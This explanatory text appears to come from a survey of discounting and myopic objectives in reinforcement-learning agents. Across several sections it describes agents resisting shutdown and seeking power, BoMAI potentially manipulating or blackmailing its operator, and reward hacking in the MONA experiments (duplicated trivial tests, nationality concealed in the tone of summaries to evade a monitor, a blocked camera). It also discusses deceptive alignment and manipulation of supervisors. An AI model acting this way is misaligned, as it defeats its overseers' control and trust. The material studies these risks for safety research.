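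Asymptotic optimality can require giving up a lot of reward early on. Suppose one arm of a bandit gives a reward of 0.99, one of a hundred others gives 1, and the remaining 99 give 0. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the Bayes-optimal agent stays with the 0.99 arm and forgoes a total reward of 1 over 100 steps. Thompson sampling tries about 50 of the other arms before it finds the best one, and forgoes about 50. Only Thompson sampling is asymptotically optimal here, but an operator who will run the system for a hundred steps should prefer the Bayes-optimal agent.

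### Recoverable mistakes and regret

Regret measures what an agent loses without using any weights. It is the difference between the highest expected total reward over $m$ steps and the total that the agent can expect:

$$R_m(\pi,\mu) = \max_{\pi'} \mathbb{E}^{\pi'}_{\mu}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^m r_t\Big] - \mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\mu}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^m r_t\Big]$$

If $R_m/m$ tends to zero, regret is sublinear, and the average loss per step vanishes.

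No agent can achieve this in every environment. Suppose one of two buttons leads to a reward of 1 forever and the other to 0 forever, and nothing indicates which is which. An agent that presses the wrong button has a regret of $m$ after $m$ steps, and nothing it learns afterwards can help.

The thesis therefore adds a condition called recoverability. It concerns two agents: one follows the best policy from the start, and the other follows the worst policy until step $t$ and then switches to the best. The environment is recoverable if the difference in their expected values from step $t$ onward tends to zero as $t$ grows.

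Whether an environment is recoverable depends on the weights. Suppose undoing the worst mistake takes 100 steps without reward, after which the agent again earns 1 per step. With $\gamma = 0.99$, those 100 steps account for 63% of the weight at every age, so the environment isn't recoverable. With subgeometric weights, they account for about 5% at age one million, and the share keeps falling as the agent ages.

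By the main theorem, regret is sublinear if the agent is asymptotically optimal in mean, the environment is recoverable, and the weights are always positive, never increase, and have a horizon that grows more slowly than the agent's age. If some step had zero weight, the agent could waste it without lowering its own objective. If the horizon grew in proportion to age, a single test lasting the full horizon could forgo reward equal to a constant fraction of everything the agent had earned so far.

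| Weights | Horizon | Bayes-optimal agent in finite ergodic environments | Weakly optimal policy for all computable environments | Sublinear regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric | constant | can get stuck | exists | only if recovery gets faster with time |
| Subgeometric | about $\sqrt{\text{age}}$ | learns to act optimally | exists | if the agent can always recover in bounded time |
| Power | proportional to age | learns to act optimally | no deterministic one | not covered by the theorem |

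Even an agent that knows its environment perfectly can have linear regret if it discounts, because it may accept a permanent loss in exchange for an early gain. Regret is calculated without discounting later rewards, so that loss counts in full.

Asymptotic optimality is a dubious goal in environments with traps. To be optimal in every environment, an agent has to test a trap, because it might lead to a better reward. The thesis concludes that an agent either gets caught in a trap or isn't asymptotically optimal.

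### Choosing by predicted return

AIXI plans by working through every possible future. Self-AIXI, which Catt and colleagues introduced in 2023, replaces this planning with prediction. It learns models of its environment and of its own behaviour. For each available action, it predicts the long-run return from taking that action and then following its self-model. It then takes the action with the highest predicted return.

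AIQI, introduced by Kim and Lee, also has no model of the environment. It uses a Bayesian mixture of predictors to predict returns directly from its history, and chooses the action with the highest predicted return. With a small probability $\tau$, it picks an action at random instead. AIQI compares actions only one step ahead, but its objective isn't myopic, because each prediction covers many later rewards.

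If AIQI counts the next $H$ rewards, it can't compute the return from an action until $H$ steps later. It therefore runs $N$ predictors in rotation, where $N$ is at least $H$. Each predictor makes a prediction once every $N$ steps, so the return it last predicted is available by its next turn.

Kim and Lee prove that for any tolerance $\varepsilon$ above zero, AIQI has settings that eventually keep its value within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible, with probability one. This is consistent with the impossibility of strong optimality because AIQI never stops exploring at random, so it permanently loses a little value. For $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, their conditions require $\tau$ to be at most 0.0001, $H$ to be 917 steps, and $N$ to be at least 1,307.

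The proof shows how looking one step ahead can be enough. Let $\delta_t$ be the gap between the best possible value and AIQI's value at step $t$. Let $e_t$ be the part of the gap that AIQI could close by choosing a better action now and then carrying on as usual. For a suitable choice of action at step $t$,

$$\delta_t \le \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\delta_{t+1}] + e_t$$

Applying this $L$ times shrinks the leftover gap to at most $\gamma^L$ and adds up the one-step losses, which become small as the predictions improve.

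Kim and Lee extend the result to weights that fall faster than geometric ones, so it covers only agents with a bounded effective horizon. With quadratic weights, the factor $\gamma$ becomes $t/(t+1)$, which approaches 1 as the agent's age $t$ grows. Reducing the remaining gap to 2% would take $49t$ repetitions, but AIQI's settings allow only a fixed number.

The theorem also requires a grain of truth, meaning that AIQI's predictors must include the true distribution of its own returns. This requirement is circular because those returns depend on AIQI's actions, which depend on the predictors. Kim and Lee resolve the circularity with a reflective oracle, a theoretical device that answers questions about programs that can consult the same device. They also repair the theory of Self-AIXI, whose original proof of optimality relied on assumptions they consider unjustified. With random exploration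 added, Self-AIXI has a similar guarantee.

An agent that doesn't plan can choose badly when it learns from another agent's records. In an example based on Kim and Lee's proof, each episode lasts several steps and gives a reward only at the end. The reward is 1 for choosing action 1 throughout, 0 for starting with action 1 and then deviating, and 0.3 for starting with anything else. Suppose AIQI learns from the records of an earlier agent that completed the sequence in only 15% of the episodes it started with action 1. AIQI predicts a reward of 0.15 for starting with action 1 and 0.3 for the alternatives, so it avoids action 1. An agent that had learned the rules of the environment from the same records could plan the whole sequence and get a reward of 1.

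## Objectives that stop at the step or the episode, proposed for safety

Long horizons help an agent learn, but they also give it reasons to secure its own future. Some AI safety researchers therefore propose objectives that ignore everything after the current step or the current episode, a stretch of interaction with a fixed end. If every episode lasts $m$ steps, the episode that contains step $k$ ends at step $m\lceil k/m \rceil$, where the brackets mean rounding up. The episodic weights are

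$$d^k_t = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } t \le m\lceil k/m \rceil \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

With episodes of three steps, the matrix begins like this:

| Episodic | $r_1$ | $r_2$ | $r_3$ | $r_4$ | $r_5$ | $r_6$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Decision 2 | – | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Decision 3 | – | – | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Decision 4 | – | – | – | 1 | 1 | 1 |

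These weights are not age-indexed, because the weight on $r_4$ changes from 0 to 1 at decision 4. They are not delay-indexed either, because a reward two steps away counts at decision 1 but not at decision 2.

Within an episode, the agent behaves like one with a fixed lifetime, so if episodes last 10 steps, it takes the growing offer at step 10. When $m = 1$, it is the one-step agent. Like the one-step agent, it fails the formal test of time consistency only because it is indifferent to later episodes until they begin.

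### What influence is worth

Suppose an agent can either earn 0.5 per step, or earn nothing for $c$ steps while it gains control of some resource and then earn 1 at every later step. The second option is better for the agent exactly when more than half of its remaining weight lies beyond the first $c$ steps, that is, when $c$ is less than its effective horizon. A geometric agent with $\gamma = 0.99$ will spend up to 68 steps gaining control, while an agent with quadratic weights will spend up to 999,999 steps at age one million.

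An episodic agent with ten steps left will spend at most four. If the resource pays off only after the episode ends, the agent won't give up any reward for it. This is the main safety argument for myopic objectives. It is a response to Steve Omohundro's thesis of instrumental convergence. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) summarises the thesis as the claim that an agent with a goal is likely to seek power, meaning a position from which almost any goal is easier to achieve.

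The argument has two limits. An episodic agent still has an incentive to gain influence that increases its reward before the episode ends. It is also indifferent, not averse, to influence that would be useful later, so it may acquire some by accident or because doing so helps with the current task.

Researchers also disagree about how strongly agents tend to seek power. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) challenges a formal argument by Turner and colleagues that agents tend to avoid being shut down. It objects that avoiding shutdown falls well short of pursuing a goal to the point of catastrophe, that feasible technical fixes could remove the threat, and that results that hold for most variations of an agent's values reveal little about how a particular agent will behave. If these objections succeed, the danger that myopia protects against is less certain, and myopia's drawbacks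 are harder to justify.

### Patience and the shutdown button

Thornley (2024) proves that, under conditions that seem innocuous, agents will often try to prevent or cause the pressing of their shutdown button, even when they must give up something they value to do so. The more patient the agent is, the more it will give up.

For example, suppose a shutdown would make an agent lose a reward of 1 due in ten steps. A geometric agent would give up as much as $\gamma^{10}$ of immediate reward to prevent the shutdown. That is 0.90 for $\gamma = 0.99$, 0.35 for $\gamma = 0.9$ and 0.001 for $\gamma = 0.5$. A one-step agent, or an episodic agent whose episode ends before the reward is due, would give up nothing.

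*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) explains the reasoning behind the first of Thornley's theorems. The agent can press the button, prevent the press, or leave the button alone, and each action changes the probability of shutdown. The agent reasons backward from what it expects to do later. It cares only about what is likely to follow, not whether anyone has manipulated the button. It will reliably prevent the press if it prefers what it expects to happen with the button unpressed, and reliably press the button itself if it prefers what it expects after a press.

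An agent whose weights stop before the shutdown has neither preference, so under the theorem it has no reason to interfere. But if someone might press the button with eight steps of an episode left, an episodic agent that receives a reward of 0.5 per step could lose a total of 4, so it has a reason to resist. An operator would do better to shut it down between episodes.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* notes that some proposals, as an alternative to myopia, drop the assumption that the agent is indifferent to manipulation of the shutdown button as such. An agent that isn't indifferent could be patient about its task and still leave the button alone.

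### An agent in a sealed room

Cohen and colleagues designed BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), an idealised agent with an episodic objective, because they think AIXI would eventually seek power to control its own reward. Like AIXI, BoMAI uses Bayes' rule to learn which of a huge class of possible environments it is in, and it is just as impractical to run.

BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and enters a reward between 0 and 1. If the operator presses the button that opens the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and any steps left in it pay 0. At step $j$ of episode $i$, BoMAI maximises only

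$$V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h_{<(i,j)}) = \mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\nu}\Big[\sum_{j'=j}^{m-1} r_{(i,j')} \,\Big|\, h_{<(i,j)}\Big]$$

Here $\nu$ is the world model to which BoMAI assigns the highest probability, and the steps of an episode run from 0 to $m-1$. BoMAI can affect the outside world only through the operator, after the door opens. By then all the rewards of the episode are fixed, so affecting the outside world cannot increase them.

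BoMAI may still have an incentive to gain influence inside the room. It loses reward if the operator leaves early, so it has a reason to keep the operator there until the last step. The design limits its goals to the room, which is why the room has to be secure.

BoMAI explores by letting a human mentor choose its actions for whole episodes. The probability of such an episode is proportional to how much BoMAI expects to learn from it, capped at 1. Because BoMAI starts with finite uncertainty, these episodes become rare. If the true environment and the mentor's policy are both among its hypotheses, BoMAI eventually gets at least about as much reward per episode as the mentor would. This guarantee is weaker than asymptotic optimality, but BoMAI doesn't have to test every possible trap to meet it.

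### What the agent has to believe

The room makes plans that involve the outside world useless, but BoMAI acts on its model of the world, which may be wrong. For example, one model might predict the reward that the operator enters, while another predicts the number stored in a certain memory cell. If nobody has ever tampered with that cell, both models fit everything BoMAI has seen. Under the second model, BoMAI might try to trick the operator into starting a process outside the room that changes the stored number.

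Cohen and colleagues discourage such models through the prior. A model can use unlimited memory to calculate what happens between episodes, but only $\ell$ memory cells for what happens during one. Its prior weight is proportional to $\beta^{\ell}$, where $\beta$ is between 0 and 1. With $\beta = 0.01$, ten extra cells reduce a model's weight by a factor of $10^{20}$. A model that follows the outside world during an episode should need more cells than one that treats the outside world as frozen until the door opens.

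They call a model benign if the rewards it predicts match some feature of the real world that doesn't depend on outside events caused by the current episode's actions. Their main assumption is that every sufficiently accurate model that isn't benign needs more memory during episodes than the true environment does. They then prove that

$$\lim_{\beta \to 0} P\big[\text{from some episode on, BoMAI's model is always benign}\big] = 1$$

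With probability one, BoMAI's most probable model eventually becomes accurate about the results of BoMAI's own behaviour. As $\beta$ approaches 0, it also becomes almost certain that this model will eventually use no more memory than the true environment. The proof assumes that an accurate model that isn't benign would use more memory than the true environment, so it becomes almost certain that the model will eventually be benign.

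The memory assumption is plausible, but it is the weakest part of the argument because the evidence for it is indirect. Cohen and colleagues found that, among agents with above-median scores on a public leaderboard of reinforcement-learning tasks, memory use increased with the size of the environment. This falls far short of showing that every dangerous model of a room and its surroundings needs more memory than a safe one.

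The theorem also doesn't establish when BoMAI becomes safe. Cohen and colleagues argue that BoMAI will learn early on that opening the door ends its rewards, long before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans. This seems reasonable, but they haven't proved it.

BoMAI's answers may be false even if its model is benign. It has an incentive to convince the operator, and being correct helps only as far as the operator can tell correct answers from incorrect ones. Cohen and colleagues consider this failure tolerable because the operators can come back, ask for the best argument against an earlier answer, and improve with practice. They take blackmail more seriously. BoMAI could threaten damage outside the room to get a higher reward, and it would have no reason to prevent the damage afterwards. They reply that the operator can defeat such a threat by doing nothing after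 leaving the room, since BoMAI can act outside it only through the operator.

### One-step optimisation with an overseer's approval

A one-step agent has little use if its task requires preparation. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose having an overseer judge how useful each action will be later and adding that judgment to the immediate reward. MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. In state $s$, an ordinary agent picks the action $a$ that maximises the reward plus the discounted value of the next state, whereas a MONA agent picks

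$$\arg\max_a \big( r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a) \big)$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the overseer's approval. The approval stands in for everything after the current step, much like a chess program's heuristic score.

Farquhar and colleagues prove a result similar to the one Pitis gave for $\gamma = 0$. If the approval equals the value of continuing with an optimal policy, MONA finds an optimal policy. If the approval equals the value of continuing with an expert's policy, MONA does at least as well as the expert in every state. An agent trained this way can therefore improve on the people it learns from, unlike an agent that imitates them perfectly.

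MONA is meant to prevent reward hacking, where an agent gets a high reward in a way its designer would reject. Farquhar and colleagues focus on hacks that need at least two steps, none of which is enough alone. An ordinary agent may prepare such a hack at one step because it will collect the reward at a later one. MONA gives the later reward no weight at the earlier step.

The MONA paper uses a causal diagram of states, actions and rewards to define when an agent has an incentive to control a variable. The incentive exists if some path leads from the agent's action, through that variable, to a reward included in its objective. An ordinary agent has such an incentive for all later states and rewards. A MONA agent has one only for the immediate result of its action, the immediate reward and the approval. It can still gain by misleading the person who gives the approval.

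### Three experiments

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments. In the two that used a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, both methods had the same rewards and differed only in whether the reward for the second step affected what the agent learned to do at the first.

In the coding environment, the agent first wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another copy of the model scored the tests for validity and correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. The code's reward was the share of tests it passed, minus 0.002 per character. Training used 649 problems and evaluation used 500. Because the model was already good at such problems, Farquhar and colleagues told it to act as a bad programmer, which left room for improvement.

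After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was cheating. Asked to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order, and its code returned the input unchanged. This code passed every test and was eight characters shorter than calling Python's sorting function, as the MONA agent did. Across ten runs of each method, the ordinary agent earned more training reward, but the MONA agent did better on separate, high-quality tests.

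In the loan environment, the agent summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the application using only the summary. A correct decision earned a reward of 1 and a wrong one −1. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that the applicant's income and expenses indicated the right decision 70% of the time, and nationality indicated it every time. Without nationality, the best possible average reward was therefore 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

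The ordinary agent scored higher than the MONA agent, which scored about 0.4. A monitor that penalised references to nationality found almost none in either agent's summaries. But when the researchers changed only the nationality on an application, the ordinary agent's score dropped sharply, while the MONA agent's hardly changed. The ordinary agent had learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summaries. It said that a Welsh teacher who earned \$61,468 and spent \$61,113 had a very low debt-to-income ratio, but warned that an English applicant with the same figures had very little disposable income.

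The monitor may not have caused this concealment. In one run, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally reversed the penalty, so mentioning nationality earned a reward, and the ordinary agent still hid it. They think the model already tended not to mention nationality before training. The experiment shows that an agent can learn to pass itself hidden information, but it is weaker evidence that penalising an agent teaches it to hide information.

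The third environment was a grid, usually four squares by four, with two boxes, a hole and a camera. Pushing a box into the hole added 1 to the reward, and each step subtracted 0.01. The episode ended when a box went in within the camera's view, or after 50 steps. The designers wanted the agent to push in one box, but agents with long horizons got more reward by blocking the camera with one box and then pushing both in. The MONA agent pushed in one box, guided by approval calculated from a policy that behaved as intended.

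The researchers also varied the horizon and the quality of the approval in this environment. When they added random noise to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to complete the task. Even with a lot of noise, some intermediate horizons gave good performance without hacking. Besides keeping an agent from discovering a hack, MONA can remove one it has already learned. In another test, the researchers started with a neural network that always blocked the camera, and training with MONA removed this behavior.

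Another environment, in which two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, gave no clear result. The researchers expected ordinary training to teach the agents to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried this but didn't keep it up, so MONA had no hacking to prevent.

### The price of approval

In the coding and loan environments, the reward that MONA gave up came from cheating. In other tasks, MONA could also give up reward from good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in the Go program AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol. The move looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. No overseer would have approved of it beforehand, so an agent trained with MONA would probably not have learned it. In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues judged MONA unnecessary for the systems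 of the time and recommended better monitoring first. They wanted MONA ready for systems whose plans people can no longer check.

An overseer who tries to improve the approval by looking at what actually happens next can bring the problem back. In the loan environment, the researchers based the approval for each summary on the decision that a frozen copy of the model made after reading it. The agent then learned to write summaries whose tone led the frozen model to the profitable decision, so nationality affected the outcome again. In the extreme case, the overseer lets the episode run and uses the final reward as approval, which is ordinary reinforcement learning.

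The designer can also choose a horizon between one step and the whole episode by counting the rewards in a moving window and adding approval at its end. In the grid, longer windows improved performance but made hacking more common. A longer window can also reduce performance. Farquhar and colleagues give an example in which an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 in total and one that looks two steps ahead earns −91, because a path that seems good over two steps turns out badly later.

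MONA doesn't prevent hacks that take only one step. For instance, the coding agent could write code that recognises each test and prints the expected answer. The designer therefore has to make the steps small enough for the overseer to judge each one accurately. For a very capable agent, the steps might have to be very small.

### When training looks further ahead than the objective

Setting $\gamma = 0$ doesn't guarantee a myopic agent. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, showed this with a prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous action:

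| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 1/2 more now, but it lowers the next reward by 1. An agent that always cooperates averages 0, and one that always defects averages −1/2. If only the immediate reward counts, the agent should defect.

A simple learning algorithm with $\gamma = 0$ learned to defect. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Many of the resulting agents cooperated. Learners that had been cooperating benefited from their own earlier cooperation, so they scored better and the procedure copied them. Selection between learners therefore favoured long-run reward, even though each learner's objective was still myopic.

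Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from experience, sometimes failed even without a population. Suppose that a share $p$ of the agent's experiences with each action came just after it had taken the same action. Its estimates are then

$$Q(\text{defect}) = \tfrac{1}{2} - p \qquad\qquad Q(\text{cooperate}) = p - 1$$

If the agent's previous action is equally likely to have been cooperating or defecting, defecting looks better, with an expected reward of 0 compared with −1/2 for cooperating. If the probability $p$ that the previous action matched the present one is above 3/4, cooperating looks better, because the agent attributes the effect of its previous action to its present one. In three of five runs, the agent kept cooperating 80 to 90% of the time.

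As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues moved the learners between copies of the environment at every step, so that when one learner cooperated, a different one got the benefit. In the prisoner's dilemma, this reduced cooperation nearly to the level seen without population-based training, although cooperation stayed as high as 20% with ten learners and selection after every step. The remedy didn't work well in a simulated news recommender, where population-based training had led to larger changes in users' interests.

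Each agent's policy in the prisoner's dilemma was a single number, so these results don't indicate how often the problem occurs in large systems. But they show that a designer who wants a myopic agent has to check every stage that selects between agents, as well as the discount factor.

### Far-sighted plans under a myopic objective

An agent may also learn aims that differ from the objective used to train it. In *Open Problems with Myopia*, Xu and Hubinger distinguish myopic training from myopic cognition, in which the agent's own reasoning ignores later rewards. They hope myopic cognition would rule out deceptive alignment, where an agent behaves well during training to pursue other aims later. But myopic training doesn't ensure myopic cognition. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that MONA removes only training's incentive for multi-step hacks. If developers give a model a stable character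 by other means, the model may have its own reasons to carry out such a hack.

The grid experiment partly addresses this concern, because MONA removed a hack that the agent had already learned. But training could remove the hack because it led to actions with lower immediate reward and approval. Training can't correct a long-term aim this way if the aim never lowers the agent's score at any step.

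Xu and Hubinger argue that even an agent that cares only about the present can act in far-sighted ways. In one example, Alice and Bob play a prisoner's dilemma once. The table gives Alice's payoff followed by Bob's.

| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice cooperates | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| Alice defects | 2, −1 | −1, −1 |

Suppose there is a 50% chance that the game swaps their actions, so that each player gets the payoff for what the other tried to do. If exactly one of them tries to defect, each has an expected payoff of (2 − 1)/2 = 0.5. If both cooperate they still get 1, and if both defect they still get −1. Alice now does better by cooperating, whatever Bob does. The same is true for any chance of a swap above 1/3.

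The players are still impatient and selfish, but each is uncertain whose action will determine their own payoff. Xu and Hubinger apply the same idea to an agent that doesn't know which step it is at. Suppose that pressing a button gives the agent 1 now, but every agent after step 1,000 loses a total of 10. If the agent thinks there is more than a 10% chance that it is already past step 1,000, it won't press the button, even though it cares only about the present step.

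In another of their examples, pressing the button gives 1 in this episode and −10 in the next. An agent may reason that its predecessor thinks exactly as it does. If it presses, its predecessor probably pressed too, so it expects 1 − 10 = −9. If it refrains, it expects 0. An agent that treats its choice as evidence of its predecessor's choice therefore won't press the button, but one that considers only the effects of its choice will, because it can't change what its predecessor did.

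Xu and Hubinger tentatively propose a deliberately limited decision theory, under which an agent always defects against copies of itself and never doubts which step it is at. An agent that reasons only from the effects of its actions meets several of their requirements, but they worry that it would rewrite itself to use a different way of reasoning that earns more reward. This worry seems weaker for a strictly one-step agent, since most of the benefit of rewriting itself would come after that step.

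A commenter on *Open Problems with Myopia* argues that common training methods already push reward-seeking agents towards defecting in such dilemmas, unless something also selects between whole policies, as in Krueger and colleagues' experiments. According to another comment, designers probably could not control an agent's beliefs about its situation precisely enough, and doing so would probably be about as hard as aligning the agent.

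Myopia also doesn't determine what an agent wants. Xu and Hubinger point out that for any sequence of actions, some myopic objective would produce it. For example, an agent could care only about not pressing the button at the present step. They consider such cases unlikely in practice, but proving that an agent is myopic would not prove that it is safe.

### Whether approval brings long-term aims back

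In a 2020 post, *Arguments Against Myopic Training*, Richard Ngo questioned whether replacing reward with approval makes an agent any safer. Suppose a supervisor wants an agent to collect berries and approves of whatever will lead to more of them, including gathering tools and land if that helps. The agent then learns to acquire resources, just as it would have if it had maximised the number of berries over a long period, even though the long-term aim is now in the supervisor's judgment instead of the agent's weights.

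Defenders of myopic training reply that the supervisor would disapprove if the agent tried to take over the world for the sake of berries. Ngo's side can answer that a supervisor could also give that plan a low reward in ordinary training. The two sides then disagree about which kind of mistake is more dangerous. A small error in a long-term reward can make a catastrophic plan the best one available, and a capable agent may find that plan before any person thinks of it. If the error is in approval instead, it makes one action look somewhat better than it is, and the agent gains nothing from building on it later. This seems to be an advantage of myopic training, but only if people are better at judging proposed actions than at writing down rewards.

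The drawback of using approval instead of ordinary rewards is that people have to do more of the planning. The supervisor, rather than the agent, has to predict which plans will succeed. The agent can exceed the supervisor's ability only as far as the supervisor can recognise good actions they hadn't thought of.

The agent can also manipulate its supervisor. Xu and Hubinger adapt an example of Ngo's in which an agent plans to write a novel full of propaganda in favour of AI. Reading the novel may persuade the supervisor to approve, but a supervisor who doesn't read it is less able to predict its effects and has less basis for a decision. If supervisors reject whatever they can't assess, the agent can take only actions whose benefits are immediate and easy to explain.
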